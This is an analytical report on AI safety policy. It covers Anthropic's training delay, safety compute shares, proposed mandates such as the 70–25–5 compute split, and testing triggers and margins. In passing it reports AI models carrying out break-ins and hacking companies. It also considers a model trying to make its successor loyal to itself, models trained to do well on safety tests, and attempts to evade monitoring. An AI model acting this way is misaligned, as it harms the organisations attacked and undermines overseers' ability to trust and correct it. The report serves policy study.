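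Anthropic's longest delay in 2026 is harder to attribute to an incident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He denied that any specific incident or concern had prompted the delay, but the announcement followed months of break-ins and growing public pressure, which may have influenced the decision. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to the pre-training of a new model. This may be the same delay, so adding the two together could count it twice.

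Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, six weeks of progress in 2026 was worth about three months in 2025, though Anthropic lost less than that because only pre-training stopped.

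The delay partly benefits Anthropic itself. According to the prospectus, the delay was needed to protect model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and other intellectual property from theft. Outsiders also benefit, since a thief could remove a model's safeguards, but a company has strong reasons of its own to guard its most valuable asset. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

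Rivals have rarely slowed down in response to one company's pause. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's pace. Anthropic did pause some training that summer, but it was dealing with its own break-ins. It later released Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company explained that his call concerned future models able to automate AI research completely. That position is consistent, but this major launch still came during OpenAI's September pause, while OpenAI was repairing its defences.

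Amodei, quoted by the blogger thezvi, says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. His examples include delaying its Mythos model, strictly filtering questions about biology and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The blogger accepts that these choices hurt Anthropic commercially but thinks the company had little choice in several of them. Outsiders can't easily tell which ones, because they don't know what Anthropic would have done without the pressure.

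### What developers spend on safety

In a rare disclosure, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July 2026 went to safety. For research carried out by AI agents, the share was 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment (making models act in line with human intentions), interpretability (studying how models work inside) and evaluations as examples of what counted as safety.

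Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This lowers its reported safety share, so here the company resisted the temptation to relabel capability work as safety work. But Anthropic itself decided which projects advanced both equally, and the figures cover a single week, which may be unusual. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to have outside evaluators monitor such measures.

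The prospectus gives no figure for spending on safety research, as The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports, although it acknowledges that safety competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. A rough estimate is still possible. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety throughout the period, the cost was about $360 million. The percentage depends heavily on what it is a percentage of:

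| Compared with | Total, first half of 2026 | Estimated safety compute as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion | 6% |
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 4% |
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | 2% |

The estimate assumes that the July week was typical and that Anthropic and Tom's Hardware defined research the same way. It also leaves out salaries and any safeguards that run while customers use the models. A low share of compute doesn't prove low effort either. As Anthropic points out, safety research often needs less compute than training a large model, so a team could have all the chips it could use and still be short of researchers or good ideas.

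Figures for staff are just as incomplete. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and then announced that it was moving more than 100 others. Many of the first group came from the teams that train and run its models, so the company gave up some capability work. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the workforce at about 5,300, which makes the later group about 2% of it. Without knowing how many people already worked on safety, nobody can tell whether the transfer increased the safety staff slightly or doubled it.

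OpenAI has disclosed that its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models, Help Net Security reports. This is a substantial continuing expense, but it is not 20% of OpenAI's total compute, and the figure doesn't show how much the company spends on safety research. Comparable figures for the share of compute that OpenAI, Google and Meta devote to safety research do not appear to be public.

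Developers' commitments to buy compute are far larger than any of these safety figures. Reported totals for Anthropic vary because they count different things. Citing an early, confidential prospectus, Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the compute. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that MarketWatch reached up to $807 billion by including potential spending, and that the total was redacted in the public filing of 26 October. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion for long-term purchases and leases, mostly for compute, with about half due through 2030.

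An opinion article on Common Dreams argues that such commitments give a company a powerful incentive not to pause, even if its own safety researchers recommend it. That is plausible for a long pause. Anthropic warns investors that training delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. It would also still owe most of the money it has committed.

The argument is weaker for a short pause in training. Anthropic shares its compute among all its activities and has had more demand from customers than it could serve, so chips that stop training a new model could earn money by running existing ones. In the first half of 2026, the company took in nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent serving customers, although extra capacity might earn less. It also held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Anthropic can afford a six-week pause, so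 it mainly risks falling behind its competitors.

### Why the record can't measure the shortfall

The record shows something about how much safety work developers do, but almost nothing about how much would be best for everyone. In the earlier spending model, a developer that raised its safety spending from $3.2 billion to $5 billion out of conscience would make a real sacrifice and still be $7.4 billion short of that optimum.

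A company can break a safety pledge and still do more than enough. Suppose it pledged 20% of its compute to safety when the best share was 8%, and then delivered 10%. People should trust its promises less, but requiring 20% would waste compute.

Incidents also distort the record because they prompt both safety measures and disclosure. On 21 July, OpenAI said its models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins on 30 July, and Meta disclosed one on 5 August. Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but Google revealed this only on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Before that inquiry, a comparison of public records would have made Google look the safest of the four.

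Careful monitoring can make a company look worse. Suppose two developers each have ten break-ins a year. One examines all its records, finds nine break-ins and pauses after each. The other examines only a few records and finds one. The first will look more dangerous to anyone comparing detected break-ins, although people who count pauses will consider it more responsible.

A company may abandon a risky experiment, or refuse its testers another week, without announcing it. Companies have good reason to publicise their sacrifices, and former employees are more likely to speak about quarrels than about requests that managers granted. A count of the known cases on each side would therefore mostly reflect what people chose to reveal.

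Records of ordinary decisions would be more informative than another list of pauses. If a developer logged each request for more testing time or compute, with the reason and the answer, an examiner could see how much time and money the company was willing to give up for safety. The examiner could then check whether the refused tests would have found faults that appeared after release. This would show whether developers regularly turn down safety work that later proves worthwhile, although it would not show how much safety work is best.

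## Requiring a minimum share of computing power or research spending for safety

### The call for a third

The best-known figure for how much developers should spend on safety, one third, comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). In it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. They also argued that some problems, such as checking a model that can give false but convincing answers, won't disappear as models grow, so they need direct work.

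Bengio and colleagues gave no calculation for the one-third figure. They described it as comparable to spending on capabilities, although a company that spent exactly a third on safety would still spend twice as much on everything else. They also appealed for this share rather than proposing a law to require it. They explicitly called for legal requirements on other matters, such as outside auditors' access to models.

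The research they had in mind includes studying how models work inside, testing for dangerous capabilities and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. It also includes reducing bias and making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, and banks and hospitals already pay for predictable models. A developer that counted all such work might get close to a third with little change to what it already does, so the figure means little unless the rule defines which research counts.

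They point out that better tests would allow other kinds of safety margin to be smaller. In the earlier virus test, a margin of 10 points stopped nearly all models at the danger level but also failed half of those whose true score was 50. If researchers halved the test's typical error, a margin of 5 points would stop just as many models at the danger level and fail only 2% of those at 50.

### Becker's bill

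Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act, which he announced in October 2026, would legally require a minimum share for safety. Its public reports and independent verification would let outsiders check compliance, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's 20% pledge.

Neither the percentage nor a definition of safety research appears to be public, and Becker may still be working on both. KALW reports that he was hosting a two-day forum with AI experts that week on what safety research developers do and what gaps remain. He probably hasn't formally introduced the bill. KALW describes it as introduced in one place and as still to come in another, but CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says California legislators can't propose bills again until they return on 7 December.

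The phrase "a percentage of their research" is also ambiguous, because a company could measure its research by spending, staff or compute, and the choice can determine whether it complies. KALW describes the reports as covering "investments", which suggests spending.

The bill is separate from the package that Governor Newsom wants to sign before he leaves office. His administration has drafted the package, and he wants lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, as Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (2026). CalMatters' list of the recommendations behind the package includes no minimum share for safety. But developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, and Wiblin says they would report every quarter how they divide their compute. Those reports would help anyone setting a minimum, because a percentage chosen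 without them could be lower than the share every developer already devotes to safety.

### The 70–25–5 split

The most detailed design is in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group published in August 2026. Its members wrote it in about a week and call the proposals tentative. They want to slow the development of more capable models, give safety researchers more to work with, and still let companies earn money. They would do this by dividing each frontier developer's compute as follows:

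- At least 70% goes to external inference, which means running finished models for paying customers.
- At least 25% goes to safety research whose results and code the company publishes. The company can also donate this compute to outside safety non-profits.
- The remaining 5% is available for capability research, including training new models and running AI systems that help with the research.

The split would affect capability research most. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at most 27–38% of the company's compute spending went to serving paying customers. If safety took about 4%, as the earlier estimate suggests, at least 58% went to capability research and internal use. The split would reduce that share to 5%, a cut of more than 90%.

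The AI Futures Project would also give safety a larger share of research than Bengio and colleagues proposed. They asked for a third of the research budget, whereas the AI Futures Project asks for a quarter of all compute. Customers would receive 70% of compute, leaving 30% for research, so safety would get 83% of research compute. Anthropic's comparable figure in its July 2026 disclosure was about 6%.

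A developer could try to get round the minimum for customers, for instance by selling computing time to a friendly outside firm, having that firm generate training data with the developer's models, and then buying the data back. This would count as customer use even though it was really capability research. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data.

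The full split would apply from about the point the group calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Members' median estimates of when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Until then, the group recommends a pilot with a safety minimum of 5–20%.

### Why publish the work

The publication requirement spares regulators from judging what counts as safety research. For example, training a model to check its own reasoning for mistakes might help catch a model that is deceiving its users, but it might also make the model better at mathematics, which customers will pay for. The company knows which result it wanted, but an inspector would have to guess. The AI Futures Project expects most research to have both safety and commercial benefits, so its members would have auditors check whether the company has published the work,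 which is much easier.

Publication should also make cheating less attractive. A company that used its safety compute to find a faster way of training models would have to share the method with every rival, so it would pay for all of the research without gaining a lead. Outside researchers could also read the results and would notice if a supposed safety programme mostly produced faster training methods.

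This argument is good but overstated. Under a floor, the company has to use the compute for published work either way, so the compute is no longer a reason to avoid capability research. It only has to compare the gains from publishing a safety result and a capability result, and the capability result may well be worth more. Its engineers will have worked with the new method for months before a rival reads about it, and they will know which variations failed. The company can also favour methods that work best on its own chips. A short publication deadline would remove some of this advantage, but not what its staff have learned.

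Publication can also make the research less useful. The most informative experiments often use the company's newest model and its training code, since some faults may appear only there. But publishing those experiments could reveal commercial secrets, so the company might study an older or smaller model instead and learn less about the one it is about to release. To address this problem, the AI Futures Project would exempt some material from publication in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for more exemptions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that the company still published any capability progress.

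The group also describes an alternative that it considers competitive with its own design. Companies could keep the research secret, while auditors confirmed that it was about safety and estimated how much each company would gain by using any capability insights in its best models. The government would then adjust the floor based on those gains. This would allow experiments on the newest models, but auditors would again have to make the difficult judgements that publishing the research avoids.

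Neither version fits containment very well, although the case for a mandate is especially strong there. A company can't safely publish the details of how it monitors its AI agents, since anyone trying to evade the monitoring could use them. If monitoring doesn't count as published safety work, it presumably has to come out of the 5% for capabilities, and a company with so little compute for capabilities would be under strong pressure to cut its monitoring. A better rule would exempt monitoring from the split and have auditors check that the exempted compute is really used for monitoring.

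### How much relabelling costs

Under the full split, labelling even a small amount of capabilities work as safety research makes a large difference. If 5 of the 25 percentage points of compute set aside for safety actually advance capabilities, capability compute doubles from 5% to 10%, while safety research shrinks by only a fifth, from 25% to 20%.

This can also happen without any dishonesty. The AI Futures Project assumes that genuine safety research will advance capabilities as much as another 5 points of capability compute would. Safety then keeps all of its 25 points, but the effective share for capabilities is still 10%.

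Doubling the compute doesn't double the speed of progress. In Gan's model, the speed of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it receives, so going from 5% to 10% makes it about 41% faster at a given moment. The model starts at Automated Coder and ends when AI outperforms top human experts in virtually all mental work. Gan takes the full-speed time between the two, 18 months, from an example by the AI Futures Project and assumes that half of all compute goes to capability research. Putting other shares into Gan's equations gives the following times:

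| Division of compute (customers–safety–capabilities) | Safety compute that advances capabilities | Effective share for capabilities | Time to the end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–5–25 | None | 25% | 22 months |
| 70–5–25 | All 5 points | 30% | 21 months |
| 70–25–5 | None | 5% | 33 months |
| 70–25–5 | 5 points | 10% | 28 months |
| 70–25–5 | All 25 points | 30% | 21 months |

Without relabelling, the full split delays the end point by 15 months. Relabelling a fifth of the safety compute cuts the delay to 10 months. The exact figures depend on Gan's assumptions, including that total compute doubles every six months.

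The table also helps explain why the AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5%. Its members want the first minimum to be low enough that little harm would follow even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities. In the table, complete cheating brings the end point forward by one month with a 5% minimum and by 12 months with a 25% minimum. Starting low lets regulators find out how much companies cheat, and how much honest safety research also advances capabilities, while the possible harm is still small. A 5% minimum would also be close to the share Anthropic already seems to devote to safety, although the company would have to publish far more of the work.

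As long as companies meet the minimum share of compute for customers, capability research can't exceed 30% of compute, however they use the rest. A safety minimum alone doesn't set such a limit. If a law required only that 25% go to safety, a company could take all of it from customers' share and leave capability research unchanged. Enforcing the minimum for customers therefore matters more if the main goal is to slow capability research.

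### Money, staff or compute

Becker's bill seems to refer to money, the AI Futures Project counts compute, and a law could also count people. The choice matters a great deal. Imagine a developer that spends $10 billion a year on research, with $2 billion going on staff and $8 billion on compute. Safety takes up 20% of the staff budget, or $400 million, and 4% of the compute, or $320 million. Suppose the law sets a floor of 10%:

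| What the law counts | Safety share | Result | A cheap way to raise the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20% | Passes | Give product engineers safety titles |
| Money | 7.2% | Fails | Charge the safety team more for its chips |
| Compute | 4% | Fails | Make experiments larger than necessary |

Staff numbers are simple to collect, but developers can easily change job titles, and many researchers divide their time between safety and other work. Staff numbers also become less meaningful as AI agents do more of the work, because a count of employees leaves out the agents.

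A spending requirement is flexible, because a company that is short of researchers can hire some and one that is short of ideas can fund a university. But companies have a lot of freedom in how they divide shared costs. If the developer in the example charged its safety team twice as much for the same chips, its recorded safety spending would rise from $720 million to $1.04 billion. The safety share would then be just over 10%, and the company would comply without running any extra experiments. A law based on spending would therefore need to set the price that companies charge their own teams for compute.

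Compute is harder to misstate, because data centres keep records of what their chips run. The law should count arithmetic operations rather than hours of chip time, since a company could otherwise meet the floor with its oldest chips. It would also have to count compute that the company rents from others. The larger problem is waste. To reach 10%, the developer in the example would have to raise its spending on safety compute from $320 million to $800 million. If it hired nobody, each safety researcher would have to use two and a half times as much compute, whether or not they had good experiments to run.

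Compute is therefore the natural basis for a limit on capability research, which uses a great deal of it. A minimum for safety research would probably do less harm if it were set in money, since the company could spend it on whatever is scarce. But a spending minimum requires more accounting work and gives companies more opportunities to game the accounts.

### What counts as safety work

Regulators can define safety work less exactly under a publication requirement, but without any definition, a company could count any research it published towards the minimum. A definition is even more necessary for a law based on money or staff.

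The simplest way to define safety work is to list topics, as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* does. An auditor can apply a list without guessing at motives. But a topic such as predictable behaviour includes both research that stops a model from escaping and research that stops it from giving wrong flight times. The law could instead count only work that the company wouldn't have done without it. This fits the economic argument better, since a minimum that existing work can satisfy doesn't reduce the shortfall. But nobody can observe what the company would have done, and a company that had done very little before the law could count almost everything.

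A more workable test is who would suffer if the company neglected the work. If it would mainly be the company's own customers, competition already gives the company a reason to do it. Under this test, training a model to stop inventing legal cases is product work, while testing whether it would help a stranger make a weapon is safety work. Protecting a model from theft is harder to classify because it benefits both the company and outsiders. Regulators could count toward the minimum only the protection beyond what a careful company would buy for its own sake, though they would have to use judgement to set that level.

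A law would need a rule for classifying projects that advance both safety and capabilities. It could copy Anthropic's rule, which counts them as capability work. That would make it harder to relabel capability work as safety work, but it would also discourage some of the most useful research. For example, a method that makes a model flag uncertain answers helps both customers and inspectors, but it would not count towards the company's minimum. Counting half of each mixed project would be fairer, but it would encourage companies to describe ordinary product research as mixed. Anthropic's rule seems better if the minimum starts low, because companies could meet it with projects that are clearly safety work and continue mixed projects for commercial reasons.

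People also disagree about whom safety research should protect. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post wants part of any safety allocation to go to the welfare of the AI systems themselves, including research on whether training causes them something like distress, and doesn't want the whole design to assume that it doesn't. AI welfare may be a worthwhile subject, but it has little to do with protecting people from dangerous models. If legislators want research on both, they should set separate minimums, because a company could meet a single minimum with whichever research slowed it down least.

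### Who gives up the compute

Gan compares taking extra compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. When safety already has about 15% of compute, Gan finds that another percentage point taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than a point taken from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each stronger model arrives. However, customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research would release once it had finished.

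Which source is better therefore depends on how many of those chips customers could use. In Gan's baseline, customers should give up the compute if they would end up with more than 63.5% of it after capability research finishes. Below that level, capability research should contribute too. The answer also depends on capability research's initial share of compute. If that share is above about 64%, capability research is the better source in either case, because losing a percentage point would delay it very little. Gan argues that Anthropic is in this position because at least 73% of its spending on compute goes to things other than paying customers. But that figure includes safety research and internal use, so the share for capability research alone may be below the threshold.

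If a law sets only a minimum share for safety, the company chooses what to cut to meet it. A company in a close race will be reluctant to slow its next model, so it may give customers slower service or higher prices instead. A legislator who wants the safety share to come out of capability research has to protect the customers' share as well, as the AI Futures Project would.

Gan also finds that safety research should get more of its compute early, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. The early period in Gan's model begins at Automated Coder, so starting at 5% and moving up to 25% would be consistent with this finding if regulators ran the pilot before then. If they began the pilot only at that point, safety research would get its smallest share when it was worth most.

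### Waiting for a threshold

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, proposes first setting thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, rather than requiring a fixed share for safety in advance. If a developer crossed one, government would give it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to making further automation safer or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Under the paper's test, any rule must also have little downside if the danger never arrives.

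A permanent floor of 25% clearly fails that test. If automated research turned out to be harmless, developers would have used a quarter of their compute to guard against a danger that didn't exist. A 5% floor might pass, because published research on reliable tests would be useful anyway. The minimum for customers does well on another of their criteria, that a policy should speed up the use of existing AI or at least not slow it much.

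The weakness of waiting for a threshold is that safety research takes time. Fist and colleagues say that AI capability is doubling about every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. If a safety project began when a threshold was crossed and took a year, capability would have doubled nearly twice in software development and more than twice in cybersecurity by the time it finished. A developer can move chips to safety work much faster than it can train researchers or find a method that works. A trigger is therefore better suited to restricting capability research than to starting the research needed to make those restrictions unnecessary.

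Legislation also takes time. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post argues that no existing federal statute explicitly covers how companies divide their compute, and estimates that an enforceable rule would take four to six years. Another replies that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Even if Congress acted that quickly, a law written in the days after a disaster would probably not define safety research carefully. A threshold would work much better if Congress had already decided what should happen when a developer crossed it.

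The two proposals have much in common. The AI Futures Project would also wait for a milestone before applying its full split, and Fist and colleagues want preparation to start now. They differ mainly on whether companies should have to do any additional safety research in the meantime. A low minimum that applies now and rises automatically at a threshold would combine the two proposals. It would keep some research going at modest cost, and companies would know in advance what they must do at the threshold.

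California's recommendations include a different sort of trigger, under which the state could cap the share of compute that goes to AI systems doing AI research if it judged the risk unacceptable. Wiblin warns that the law would have to define AI research so that companies can't avoid the cap by relabeling their work. A cap would create the opposite temptation from a safety minimum, and companies might describe AI research as customer service or routine engineering. It would also limit safety research, since AI agents do some of it. At Anthropic, safety's share of the research compute used by agents was twice its share of all research compute. Exempting safety research would solve that problem, but regulators would again have to decide what counts as safety research. Wiblin also notes that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra left the cap out when he named the parts of the plan he welcomed.

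### Inputs and results

The most serious objection to any safety floor is that it measures effort rather than how safe the models are. A company can spend a third of its budget on safety and still release a dangerous system because its researchers studied the wrong problem or its managers ignored what they found. Another company might discover a cheap method that removes most of the danger, but the floor would require it to keep spending as much as before, so it would have less reason to look for such methods.

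More compute may also add little to what developers learn about safety. In Gan's model, half of what a developer normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from sources such as observing models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising that share from 5% to 25% therefore increases the rate of learning by only about 62%. These proportions are assumptions, and a field held back mainly by a lack of chips would gain more. But Bengio and colleagues themselves didn't know whether technical work could solve the central problems in time.

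The AI Futures Project accepts much of this criticism of its own design. Most of the extra time gained from a fixed division of compute comes while models are still relatively weak, but the group would prefer to slow down later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with safety research. And if a company caught its current model trying to make the next one loyal to itself, the right response would be to withdraw the current model, but the company could keep running it and still comply with the split. For these reasons, the group would prefer a legal cap on risk if regulators could make one work.

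Its main reply is that people can count inputs. Gan cites research showing that compute is detectable and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training models or running them. Nobody can directly measure the probability of a catastrophe, so a company can argue with an assessor about whether its risk is 1% or 3%, and an official who dislikes the company can push the estimate up. It is much harder to argue about whether customers received 70% of the chips. The AI Futures Project adds that corruption would be easier to catch because a breach would be on record.

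This reply is much stronger for the customers' share than for the safety share. An auditor can count the chips assigned to a safety team, but the count is useful only if the team is doing safety research, which measuring computing power can't establish. Publication lets more people examine the work but doesn't establish its quality. The AI Futures Project would raise the floor to 25% only once the early version seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress, so someone will have to judge the results.

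One advantage of a modest minimum share over a rule based on results is that it could lead companies to fund longer-term research. A company that has to keep its current risk low will spend its money on its current model. It has little reason to fund research that may become useful in three years, perhaps to a rival. The AI Futures Project lists this among the weaknesses of the risk cap it prefers. A minimum share would still be a poor substitute for checking whether the model a company is about to release is dangerous.

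## Requiring testing time and a margin below the danger level

### Where to put the trigger

Developers keep improving a model between tests. If a law required stronger safeguards only after a test showed that a model had reached the danger level, people might already have been using a dangerous model for weeks. The safeguards also take time to build. A rule therefore needs a trigger below the danger level, a measured capability at which the safeguards must already be in place. How far below depends on how fast capability grows between tests and how inaccurate the tests can be.

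A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Suppose experts decide that a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, because it could then carry out a long cyberattack alone. Suppose also that the horizon doubles every four months, roughly the pace that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2026, and that tests are three months apart. The horizon then grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, between tests.

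The possible measurement error is larger than the growth between tests. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, with an upper bound of 55 hours, which is 3.4 times as high. If the true horizon can exceed the measured one by that factor, and can then grow by a factor of 1.68 before the next test, the combined factor is about 5.8. Dividing 160 hours by 5.8 gives a trigger of 28 hours. A model that measured 28 hours might have a true horizon of 95 hours, and its successor could reach 160 by the next test.

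Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most:

| Case | Growth between tests | Possible error | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1.68 | 3.4 | 28 hours |
| The horizon doubles every seven months | 1.35 | 3.4 | 35 hours |
| Tests are one month apart | 1.19 | 3.4 | 39 hours |
| The test errs by a factor of 1.5 at most | 1.68 | 1.5 | 63 hours |

Testing three times as often helps much less than testing more accurately. Accuracy is also the more urgent problem, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A regulator who chose the 28-hour trigger could not reliably tell when a model had crossed it. Until someone builds longer tasks, the trigger could be no higher than 16 hours.

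Developers also have to start work on the safeguards before the trigger. If the work takes six months, the horizon grows by another factor of 2.8, so they would have to begin when the measured horizon reaches 10 hours, which Claude Mythos Preview already exceeds.

Because the margin allows for both a large measurement error and rapid growth, it can require safeguards too early. If the 28-hour measurement was exactly right, the safeguards arrive about ten months before they are necessary. Drafters can recover some of that time by requiring a test of every new version before anyone, including the developer's own staff, uses it. Most of the allowance for growth then becomes unnecessary, and the trigger rises to about 47 hours. Some allowance should remain, because better tools can still make a finished model more capable.

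### How companies and the EU have written margins

The first company policies measured the distance to the danger level in computing power. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. It set a margin of a sixfold increase so that training could safely continue during testing. OpenAI's draft framework of the same year called for tests at every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

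Compute was a convenient measure because a developer knows it before training starts. But it is only a proxy for capability, and it has become a worse one now that so much improvement comes after initial training. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework instead defines the margin by capability, using alert thresholds. Crossing one means that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The reasoning is the same as in the 28-hour example, although the framework gives no general formula for how far below the critical level an alert threshold should be.

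OpenAI now ties safeguards to two levels of model capability. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm and must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level could open up entirely new routes, so it also needs safeguards during development. The levels cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Management also bears the commercial cost if it decides that a model can't be released.

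The models involved in the attack on Hugging Face were unreleased, which shows that safeguards at the point of release can come too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company also trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. These are sensible places for checks, and a law could copy them, but OpenAI still decides for itself what evidence is enough to pass.

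The EU has the most explicit wording on margins. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for later improvements in the model and for tests that miss some of what it can do. It also has to allow for people getting around safeguards or switching them off, which the 28-hour calculation leaves out and which can happen even if the trigger is reached in good time.

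The Code also mentions the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. A developer whose last three models turned out more capable than its tests had shown should therefore keep a larger margin for its next one. This is a good rule because it rewards accurate testing.

However, the Code sets no minimum size for the margin. One developer could choose a factor of six and another a factor of 1.1, and each could call it appropriate. Regulators can challenge the smaller figure, but the developer knows far more about the model than they do. A law could improve on the Code by making developers publish the factor and show how much of it covers growth, test error and weak safeguards. A regulator could then compare these amounts across companies and with later results.

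### Who tests, for how long and at whose cost

American proposals deal much more with who should test than with how long the tests should last. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee wants a federal role in testing. ARI and its allies asked for independent evaluation before companies use a model internally as well as before they release it. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not made it public by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

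The government's testing body is not ready to run mandatory tests. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in the Commerce Department, gets $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That is about a seventieth of what Anthropic alone appears to spend on safety compute in a year, if the earlier estimate of $360 million for half a year is right. The center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials could soften the center's findings to suit the industry, while others hope closeness to the president will bring it more money.

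Anthropic's draft bill relies on private evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them directly as long as the pay didn't depend on the results, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. This spares taxpayers the cost, and it seems fair for a company to pay to test its own product. But an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient even if the current fee is fixed. A regulator could avoid this by charging all developers a levy and choosing the evaluator itself.

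Developers would also have to test their own models and publish the findings, according to a company spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The framework behind the bill covers only companies that develop very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Companies of that size can afford serious testing. The published accounts of the bill describe regular reviews but give no minimum length for them.

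A rule that sets only a number of testing days can fail if testers lack computing power. Suppose they want to rule out a fault that appears more than once in 10,000 sessions. If they see no fault in *n* independent sessions, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so they need 30,000 sessions without a fault. If each session takes six hours, testers who can run 1,000 at once will finish in eight days. Testers who can run only 50 at once will need 150 days, so a month of access would cover a fifth of the work. The law should therefore guarantee a computing budget as well as a testing period.

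The period is still necessary when the budget is large. Those 30,000 runs can detect only the faults that testers thought to look for, and people need time to explore a new model and follow up odd results. Time matters more as models take on longer tasks, because a fault may appear only after an agent has worked for several days.

Drafters also have to specify when the testing period starts. Otherwise, a developer could give testers an early version on 1 March, replace it on 25 March and release the replacement on 1 April, so the testers would have spent most of the month on a model that nobody will use. The period should start when testers receive a nearly final version and restart after any substantial change. Minor updates need a shorter set of repeat tests, because requiring another month for every small correction would be wasteful and could discourage developers from fixing faults.

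Testers who can only send questions to the finished product can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or a filter is hiding it. The difference matters because a thief who stole the model could remove the filter. Testers therefore need a version without filters to judge capability, and the product with its filters in place to judge whether a refusal is robust. The AI Futures Project describes a range of access, from having the developer run a set of tests on request to working inside the company with an employee's permissions. The lower end may be enough for a capability score, but to find out whether the company trained the model to do well on safety tests, testers also need records of the training.

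### Trying a model on a few people first

Even good laboratory tests miss much of what happens when ordinary people use a model. The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a two-stage rule in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which has not been peer reviewed. The regulator first either permits full release or limits the developer to a trial with a set number of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve wider release or order the developer to withdraw the model.

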